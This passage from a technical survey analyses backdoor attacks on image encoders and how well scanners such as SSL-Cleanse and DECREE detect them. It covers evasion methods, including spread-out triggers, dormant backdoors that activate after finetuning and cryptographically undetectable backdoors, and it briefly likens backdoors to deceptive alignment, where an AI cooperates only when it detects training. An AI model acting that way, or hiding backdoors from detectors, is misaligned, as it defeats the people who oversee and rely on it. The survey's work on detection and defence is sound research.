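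Such a collapse would make the repaired encoder nearly useless, and it is hard to reconcile with the loss of one or two points that Zheng and colleagues measured. Perhaps the search had to change images so much to move them towards a cluster that learning to ignore the change damaged the encoder. The researchers may also have used an early version of the method. *GhostEncoder* describes SSL-Cleanse as a defence against two attacks, SSL-Backdoor and ESTAS, whereas the version published in 2024 targets CTRL and includes a separate search for global triggers. The figure of 24.05% may also be a mistake, because *GhostEncoder* gives the same number as an attack success rate under a different defence.

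SSL-Cleanse was not designed for this attack. The attacker controls the encoder's training, and the trigger changes with the image, whereas SSL-Cleanse searches for one fixed change.

Later papers on defending encoders often mention SSL-Cleanse without testing it. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods they compare with, but none of their results include it. They also wrongly describe it as a way of filtering poisoned images out of the training data and then retraining. Zhu and colleagues cite it but compare their own method only with other defences. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* compares seven earlier methods, and SSL-Cleanse is not one of them.

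None of these papers measured how often SSL-Cleanse detects a backdoor or raises a false alarm, so the rates of 75% and 12.3% come only from Zheng and colleagues, who developed it. They have published their code, so others could check the rates. A useful test would include many clean encoders from different developers, because the 600 in the original experiment all had the same architecture and came from two datasets. The false alarm rate could be quite different for other kinds of encoder.

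## Which backdoors trigger recovery misses, and why

SSL-Cleanse works only if the attacker's trigger is small or faint and moves different images to roughly the same region of representation space. The defender's images must also include something like the target class, the search must find the trigger, and the backdoor must be active when the scan runs.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse only on SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. Most of the evidence on other attacks comes from DECREE, an encoder scanner by Feng and colleagues that also recovers triggers but searches for them differently. The two methods may therefore miss different backdoors.

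### How DECREE scans an encoder

DECREE uses neither classes nor clusters. It searches for one small pattern that makes the encoder give very different images nearly the same vector. The search takes a batch of N clean images and adds the same mask and pattern to all of them, much as Neural Cleanse does. It then computes the average cosine similarity over all pairs of changed images,

S = (1 / N²) × sum over all i and j of similarity(f(x′ᵢ), f(x′ⱼ))

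and looks for the smallest mask that raises S above 0.99. DECREE divides the size of that mask by the largest size possible for the image and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the limit is about 102 pixels, slightly more than a square of ten by ten.

Feng's group measured the effect that this search relies on, using 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. With a clean encoder, the average similarity was 0.22 without the attacker's trigger and 0.29 with it. With a backdoored encoder, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The attacker's small patch therefore already produces the high similarity that DECREE searches for, while a clean encoder needs a much larger change. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* gives an example with 32-by-32 images, where the recovered trigger had a size of 13.55 (about 1.3% of the image) for an encoder with the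 BadEncoder backdoor and 168.82 (about 16%) for a clean encoder.

Feng and colleagues evaluated DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and two of the 111 clean ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions containing the word "one". Feng's group suggests that using several captions as targets makes the triggered images cluster less tightly.

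These results are much better than those of SSL-Cleanse, but the attacks were easier to detect. Every trigger was a patch, and when the target was an image, the evaluation included only backdoors that worked at least 99% of the time. The backdoors in SSL-Cleanse's test encoders worked 32% to 82% of the time.

DECREE is also fast, because it runs one search for the whole encoder. Scanning an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 took 15 to 20 seconds. SSL-Cleanse runs two searches per cluster and took about 20 minutes on ImageNet-100, though the larger images probably account for some of the difference.

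### A conflicting result on BadEncoder

Chen and colleagues report far worse results for DECREE in their evaluation of DEFUSE, their own runtime test. Against BadEncoder, DECREE found only 0.1% of the triggered images, and its AUPRC was 0.48, where guessing would give about 0.5. Against the CLIP Backdoor attack, its AUPRC was 0.95.

The BadEncoder figure is consistent with the original results, because Chen's group was scoring individual images, while DECREE gives each encoder a single score regardless of the image submitted. Ranking images requires another step, such as comparing each image with the recovered trigger. That step could fail on every image even if DECREE had correctly flagged the encoder, for instance because the recovered trigger was in a different corner from the attacker's.

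The encoders also differed. BadEncoder worked on 84.1% of triggered images in the DEFUSE experiments, below the 99% that Feng's group required. Tao and colleagues used DECREE to scan whole encoders, and it flagged all ten with the BadEncoder backdoor and none of ten clean ones. Five of the six researchers had also worked on DECREE, so this isn't independent confirmation, but they presumably knew how to run it.

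### Triggers that are faint or spread out

DECREE is designed for patch triggers, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on both attacks SSL-Cleanse was built for, CTRL and SSL-Backdoor. In their tests, the recovered trigger had a size of about 0.23 for each attack, more than twice the limit. They attribute the CTRL failure to its image-wide pattern and the SSL-Backdoor failure to the attack's weakness, since it worked on fewer than 10% of triggered images.

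Zheng and colleagues reported that DECREE was about 50% accurate on these attacks. A scanner that labeled every encoder clean would also score 50% if half of them had backdoors. SSL-Cleanse averaged 84.2% accuracy on CTRL and 78.5% on SSL-Backdoor. Its separate search for faint changes probably explains its advantage over DECREE on CTRL, but can't explain its advantage on SSL-Backdoor, which uses a patch.

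INACTIVE, a 2025 attack, uses a barely visible change that varies from image to image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that it worked on 99.09% of triggered images on average. They ran DECREE on encoders for six combinations of pretraining dataset and downstream task. The recovered triggers had sizes of 0.15, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.34 and 0.39, so DECREE flagged none of the encoders.

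A higher threshold would not help much. The defender would have to set it above 0.20 to catch more than one of the six, but DECREE would then also flag the clean encoder in the example above, whose recovered trigger covered 16% of the image.

Attackers can't use every faint change as a trigger, because contrastive training teaches encoders to ignore some changes, such as the recolouring and cropping used to make variants of an image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that if an encoder learns to ignore these changes completely, none of them can serve as a trigger. The encoder would give the triggered image the same vector as any other variant of that image, so the image couldn't move to the target class. Real encoders only come close to ignoring the changes completely, but the limit seems to matter in practice. When the researchers used WaNet's slight warp as the trigger in BadEncoder, the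 attack worked on only 10.93% of images on average.

It's hard to predict how SSL-Cleanse would do against INACTIVE. The search that favours faint changes might succeed where DECREE failed. But it looks for one fixed pattern, and INACTIVE changes each image differently. BadVision, another 2025 attack with a trigger that covers the whole image, should also be difficult for any search that favours small patches.

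### Triggered images that do not gather tightly

Feng's group also tested DECREE against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the encoder to keep triggered images less similar to one another. The recovered trigger had a size of 0.14, and DECREE did not flag the encoder. But the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily evade DECREE and keep a high success rate, because images that all resemble the target must also resemble each other.

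A short calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the triggered ones have an average similarity of c to a single target vector. Their mean then has a component of length c in the target's direction, so the mean itself has a length of at least c. The squared length of the mean equals the average similarity over all pairs, which gives

average similarity between triggered images ≥ c²

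If c is 0.99, the triggered images must have an average similarity to each other of at least 0.98, but if c is 0.6, the minimum is only 0.36.

The attacker only needs the downstream classifier to put the triggered images in the target class. Images in an ordinary class can differ quite a lot, so the triggered images don't need a similarity of 0.99 to one particular vector. DRUPE, a 2024 attack by Tao and colleagues, spreads them across the region that the target class occupies. The table compares DRUPE with BadEncoder. The first three rows are averages over nine combinations of pretraining dataset and downstream task.

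| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Average similarity between clean images | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Attack success rate | 99.01% | 97.65% |
| Backdoored encoders that DECREE flagged | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

DRUPE's attack success rate fell by less than 1.4 percentage points, compared with 30 points in Feng's own test. The earlier trade-off was therefore a weakness of the attack Feng tested.

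Tao's group then tested a defender who knew that DRUPE draws each triggered image towards one of a few reference images of the target class, three in these experiments. This defender used K-means to sort clean images into three clusters and ran DECREE on each, but the accuracy was only 60% on ten clean and ten backdoored encoders. The group also gave DECREE sets of images in which a chosen share moved towards the same reference image when triggered, and picked the rest at random. DECREE caught no backdoored encoders when the share was 20% or 40%, two out of ten at 60%, and nine out of ten at 80%.

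Tao and colleagues argue that a defender is very unlikely to assemble such a set by chance. They estimate that a useful search needs about 15 images. With three equally common groups, the probability that 15 random images all come from the same group is (1/3)¹⁴, or about 1 in 4.8 million.

Their experiment suggests that this requirement is too strict, because not every image had to belong to the right group. In the test at 80%, about a third of the randomly chosen images would also have belonged to it, bringing the total to roughly 87%, or 13 images out of 15. About 1 in 10,600 random sets of 15 images would have at least 13 from the same group. At 15 to 20 seconds per search, a defender could try that many sets in around two days. But each extra search would also raise the chance of finding a small trigger in a clean encoder by accident, especially since 15 images are easier to push together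 than a large batch.

Clustering images before running DECREE resembles SSL-Cleanse, but the two searches change different images. DECREE tries to make the images within one cluster more like each other, whereas SSL-Cleanse moves images from outside a cluster towards it. Those outside images can differ from each other as much as the cluster's own images do. If DRUPE's target class formed one of the defender's clusters, SSL-Cleanse might therefore find the shortcut that DECREE misses. This is an inference from how the two searches work, and neither Zheng's group nor Tao's reports testing it.

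The overlap between triggered images and clean images of the target class also hampers defences designed for ordinary classifiers, as SCAn's poor results against CTRL suggested. Chen and colleagues cite *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that such detectors don't work well on self-supervised models.

### A target class missing from the clusters

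SSL-Cleanse can only search towards clusters that exist in the defender's images, and its accuracy fell substantially when several classes were merged into one cluster. On ImageNet-100, Zheng's group measured 80% accuracy with an estimate of 100 clusters, which they call a 30% improvement over an estimate of 20. The accuracy with 20 clusters was therefore 50%, no better than guessing, if they mean percentage points, or about 62% if they mean a relative improvement.

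Zheng and colleagues also made each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the target in turn. Accuracy exceeded 75% for every class and averaged about 80%, so the method doesn't depend on choosing a convenient target. But in all these tests, the encoder had trained on the target class.

An attacker who controls training can choose a target from outside the training data. For example, Jia and colleagues used a priority road sign as the target for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. If the defender's images also come from CIFAR-10, no cluster will contain road signs.

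The triggered images may then end up far from every cluster. In an encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor, Tao and colleagues measured a distance of 0.1073 between the vectors of triggered and clean images, about 14 times the 0.0075 between two random groups of clean images. A search aimed at the clean clusters would have the wrong targets. Some of this distance may come from differences in the vectors' lengths, which SSL-Cleanse ignores because it compares only directions.

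DECREE doesn't have this problem, because it looks for any place where changed images gather. It still separated clean from backdoored encoders when Feng's group trained them on CIFAR-10, chose targets from road signs and house numbers, and gave DECREE images from STL-10. The two methods may therefore fail on different attacks. DECREE catches BadEncoder, which SSL-Cleanse might miss because it has no suitable cluster to find. SSL-Cleanse might also catch DRUPE, which DECREE misses, if the defender's images include the target class.

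### A search that stops short of the trigger

As with Neural Cleanse, the optimiser may settle on a larger change than the attacker's, and the encoder may then pass.

Having fewer images hurt SSL-Cleanse most on CIFAR-10. In Zheng's tests on encoders trained with BYOL and backdoored with CTRL, it detected 37 of 50 when the defender had 8% of CIFAR-10, but only 28 with 5%. False alarms barely changed, from eight to seven. On ImageNet-100, the same reduction lowered detections only from 40 to 38. ImageNet-100 is much larger, so 5% of it is more than 6,000 images, compared with 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

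The results on ImageNet-100 fit the expectation that weak backdoors are harder to find. Using SSL-Cleanse, Zheng and colleagues caught 34 to 38 of 50 encoders attacked with SSL-Backdoor, whose triggers worked on 32% to 35% of images, and 42 to 46 attacked with CTRL, whose triggers worked on 36% to 45%. But on CIFAR-10, they caught only 36 to 39 encoders attacked with CTRL, even though its triggers worked on 60% to 82% of images. The anomaly index may have been less reliable with just ten clusters, or the stronger attack may have used a larger change.

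The form of the change can also make a trigger harder to recover. Suppose a trigger brightens every pixel by 8 levels out of 255. Mixing in white at a strength of about 6% brightens a mid-grey pixel by the same amount, and a mask with the value 0.06 everywhere has a relative size of 0.06. That's below DECREE's limit, so a faint pattern can be small enough to flag even if it covers the whole image. But mixing in white brightens dark pixels more than light ones, so it can't copy the trigger exactly. If the encoder responds only to a precise pattern, the search may need a much bigger change to get the same effect.

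### A backdoor that is dormant during the scan

A scan before use can't find a trigger that doesn't work yet. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose trigger has little effect in the published encoder but starts working after a user finetunes the encoder on clean data. Finetuning means training the encoder further for a particular task.

Finetuning the whole encoder usually weakens a backdoor. DRUPE's success rate on one task was 96.72% when the user trained only the last layers and 48.55% when the user trained the whole model. In the dormant attack, finetuning strengthens the backdoor instead. Jin's group finetuned ImageNet encoders to sort aerial and satellite pictures into 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 encoders.

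| | Clean | Backdoored, before finetuning | Backdoored, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | – | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Flagged by Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Flagged by DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The single detection was partly luck, because Neural Cleanse flagged the model but didn't rank the real target among its five most suspicious classes. A defender would have examined or repaired the wrong ones. Five encoders is also a very small sample. A scanner that detected 45% of such backdoors would still miss all five about one time in 20.

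Dormancy explains why the scans failed before finetuning, but the backdoor was fully active by the last column, so the failures after finetuning are more likely to come from the form of the trigger. The trigger is faint and covers the whole image, changing no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 levels. DECREE recovered a different pattern from the attacker's, and its mask did not isolate any particular region.

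A test of MARTINI, a defence that reconstructs triggers and then trains the model to resist them, supports the same conclusion. The attack worked on 99.51% of images before the repair and 99.85% after it, while clean accuracy fell from 92.21% to 61.97%. Jin and colleagues say they used finetuned models, but the figures from before the repair match their results for encoders in which the backdoor was active and not yet hidden. Either way, the trigger worked when MARTINI searched for it.

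Finetuning can also undo a repair. Jin's group applied the method from *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* to the dormant encoders, after which the trigger worked on less than 4% of images. After finetuning on clean data, the trigger's success rate rose to 19.93% when the repair had used a clean reference encoder, and to 47.49% when it had used a pruned copy of the suspect encoder. A low success rate measured before finetuning is therefore not reliable evidence that the repair will last.

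The attacker has to anticipate the user's task. In a test with house numbers, the trigger changed the prediction to the target for 45.22% of eligible images after the user finetuned on similar pictures. When the user instead finetuned on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes, the figure was 0.04%. The attack also failed completely when the finetuning data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned.

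The dormant backdoor poses the same problem for SSL-Cleanse as for the other scanners, because there is no shortcut to recover if the trigger doesn't move images towards the target yet. The defender could scan again after finetuning, and SSL-Cleanse's search for faint changes might do better than DECREE, but Jin's group did not test SSL-Cleanse.

One trigger-recovery method, CLIP-Inspector, did work. It searches for triggers using images unlike those the model was tuned on. Jindal and colleagues designed it for prompt-tuned CLIP models, which users adapt by learning prompt vectors instead of retraining the whole model, so Jin and colleagues modified it for fully finetuned ones. The modified version flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. Repairing them with the recovered triggers cut the attack's success rate from about 60% in the main results to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95.07%.

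The models must already have been finetuned to reach that accuracy, since the dormant CLIP encoders classified only about 2% of the aerial pictures correctly. CLIP-Inspector therefore found active backdoors with faint triggers, not dormant ones. Jin's group doesn't report how many clean CLIP models CLIP-Inspector would flag. The failed scans by Neural Cleanse and DECREE were on ResNet-50 models, so the difference in results may come partly from the type of network.

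## What has been proved about the limits of backdoor detection

The failures described so far are failures of particular detectors, and a better detector might avoid them. Several theorems cover every detector of a given kind, under certain conditions. Most concern efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Without that limit, a detector could try every possible image.

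### Backdoors that a model's outputs don't reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training procedure with a malicious one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the backdoored classifier gives a different answer. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two procedures' classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing.

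Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography relies on it. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. A defender who sees only outputs therefore can't feasibly detect the backdoor by testing images.

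The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which is valid for only one message. STRIP would fail against such a trigger because blending changes the image, so the signature no longer matches it. If a blended copy did carry a valid signature, STRIP would have forged one, which is practically impossible for any efficient procedure under the theorem. Each copy therefore gets the prediction the original classifier would give, and the triggered image's entropy looks like a clean image's. Trigger recovery would also fail, because no single change works on many images.

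The opposite test, which treats an input as suspicious if a slight change to the image flips the prediction, might work better because almost any alteration disables the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a related defence that adds random noise to copies of the input and averages the model's answers. If the true labels and the inputs vary smoothly enough, averaging protects against changes much smaller than the noise, though it reduces accuracy somewhat. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change or design a trigger that tolerates the noise.

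*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built signature backdoors for image classifiers and found that they worked, but that checking the signatures took a lot of computation.

### Defenders who can see the weights

The construction does not hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so someone who reads the weights might notice it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a separate theorem for a defender who sees the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. It also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden weights. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored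 network from one trained without tampering.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version because the same change activates it on every input. Anyone who sees a triggered input next to its original can use the trigger. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the attacker at producing adversarial examples for these networks, so the secret gives the attacker little extra power.

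Later theorems cover more realistic networks but require other conditions. The result in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) holds for any training method, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, or scramble them so that nobody can tell how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

One theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither shrink nor stretch distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoored and honest networks then have such similar distributions that even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the gap between the distributions is about √(m/n), ignoring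 constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a gap of about 0.1, so a detector facing equal numbers of backdoored and honest networks would be right at most about 55% of the time.

The backdoor in this theorem is unusual, though, because it lets the attacker alter an image heavily while the network's output stays almost the same. An attacker could use that to hide a change from the network, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to make the network assign the image to a chosen target class.

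*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers the models most similar to the classifiers in the earlier sections. Its theorem applies to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The theorem assumes that no efficient method can detect a faint pattern hidden in a few unknown coordinates of noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA. In tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, three trigger-recovery scanners, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

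However, the proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the clean one that has random noise added to its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept this copy because it makes the same predictions as the original. That is reasonable, but honest developers rarely publish noisy copies. If a model-sharing platform could recognise the noise, it could reject every model that had it and lose few models from honest developers. The attack also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, which a buyer might notice.

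### A game for run-time detection

A run-time test may receive a triggered input, but a defender who only scans the model has none to examine. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study how much having such an input helps the defender, using a game with four steps.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that labels each input 0 or 1.
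2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, which in this game is a single complete input.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class of functions. It must give the trigger a different label from the original function and may differ from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender sees the function's complete description.

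The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so nothing about the input alone gives it away.

The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, because otherwise defence can be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose each function in a class labels one input 1 and all others 0. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose the original function that labels the trigger 1, then create the backdoored function by moving the 1 to another random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function with a 1 at one random place and an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

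For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × VC dimension × ε

or one half if that is larger. The defender takes many small random samples, labels them with the suspect function and uses each sample to predict the label of the input. Most samples miss the inputs that the attacker changed. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender raises an alarm.

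If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in a million, each sample needs about 200,000 examples, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. If the VC dimension is a million, the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing. The VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights, so for a large network the theorem helps only against attackers who change an extremely small share of inputs.

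The general method also takes exponential time. But an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, because that algorithm can make the predictions instead. Defence can also be easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applied.

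Suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves, and the backdoored tree may differ from it on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The two trees give different outputs on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. That set can be so small only if the trigger's path through at least one of the trees contains 20 or more questions. In the original tree, at most 1,000 / 2²⁰, or about 0.1%, of random inputs follow a path that long, so a long path is strong evidence of a backdoor.

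Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for a richer class of functions, all logical circuits of polynomial size. They assume that one-way functions exist and that an efficient obfuscator can make any two circuits with the same behaviour indistinguishable. The attacker can then hide the altered input so well that an efficient defender does no better than guessing, even when given the trigger and the whole circuit. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but an attacker could write the weights directly.

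They were partly interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because nothing in deceptive alignment corresponds to the randomly chosen trigger.

### Why no detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a hypothesis test and doesn't rely on cryptography. The attacker replaces a fraction of the training examples with examples from a different distribution, and someone else trains the model normally. The detector receives the model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the training data contained the backdoor.

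According to one theorem, no detector can beat guessing against every combination of clean data and attack if the number of possible examples is infinite. This remains true even if the detector receives all the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. The theorem allows the clean and backdoored distributions to overlap slightly. Without any overlap, the detector could look for an example that should never occur in clean data.

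The theorem gives a minimum size for the training set when the number of possible examples is finite. With a permitted error rate of 10% and an overlap of at most 0.1%, a universal detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten. A similar theorem for tests of single inputs shows that, if the number of possible examples is infinite and half of the inputs are triggered, any test will do no better than guessing against at least one attack.

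A toy example shows how an attacker can exploit a fixed test. The detector reduces each example to one number and checks whether those numbers have the expected distribution. The attacker flips labels and shifts the data without changing this distribution. In one run, half of 150 examples were backdoored, but the test result was not significant (p = 0.24).

The theorem is about detectors that must succeed against every possible distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs, so it doesn't rule out detectors such as STRIP or SSL-Cleanse. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attack. STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending, and SSL-Cleanse assumes that it is small or faint.

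Even a defender who knows all the possible attacks may need a long search to find a trigger. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) study a defender who has a list of possible backdoored models and wants to find a working trigger for the one in use. The defender can try candidate triggers on that model but sees only the predicted labels.

Hwang and Seok construct two such lists of possible models. Every trigger works equally often in both. How often each query returns each label, averaged over the possible models, is also the same in both. With 48 possible models, the best strategy needs at most 5 queries for one list and up to 15 for the other. With about 1.6 million models, the maximums are 20 and 524,287. An answer can rule out about half of the remaining models in the easy list, but may rule out only one in the hard list. An attack's success rate therefore doesn't determine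 how hard its trigger is to find. Hwang and Seok confirmed the predictions for up to 48 models with trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### Limits on attackers who only poison data

The cryptographic constructions need an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned data can't get the same protection from detection. If training can learn the rule that separates triggered from clean inputs, a defender can learn it by running the same training, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor.

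The defender needs as many labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs as the attacker used, and those may be very hard to get. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Because it assumes poisoned labels, it doesn't directly cover encoders trained without labels, such as those SSL-Cleanse examines.

*RPP* proves a more positive result for data poisoning. Its test adds random noise to an image many times and averages the largest change in any class probability. As with STRIP, a stable prediction is suspicious. The test sets its threshold by ranking the scores of clean images, which limits the false alarm rate without assuming that the scores are normally distributed. The paper also derives a condition that guarantees the test will flag a poisoned image. The guarantee does not cover backdoors with several triggers or targets, or attackers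 who control training.

Ordinary backdoors can also leave traces in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that flagged every backdoored language model in its experiments. But the original version also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so the paper recommends a normalised version.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

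A defender may not need to know whether a backdoor exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, you can pick a random number, say 60, and use the program to compute 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. It should return 77 and 65, which add up to 42 modulo 100. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong.

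A similar method provably works for models whose true labels are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, queries the model at both and extrapolates to the input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. Each point alone looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs can't control most of the answers. Averaging over nearby noisy copies lacks this protection, because the attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input.

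The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the input. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so for an input of n numbers, the basic theorem requires the model's usual error to be at most 1/(20n) of the error allowed in the final answer. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 1/61,000.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. All of these results depend on knowing something about the structure of the true labels, which the attacker can't change. Whether a photograph shows a cat or a ship is not close to a linear function of its pixels, so these theorems don't yet show how to repair an image classifier or encoder.
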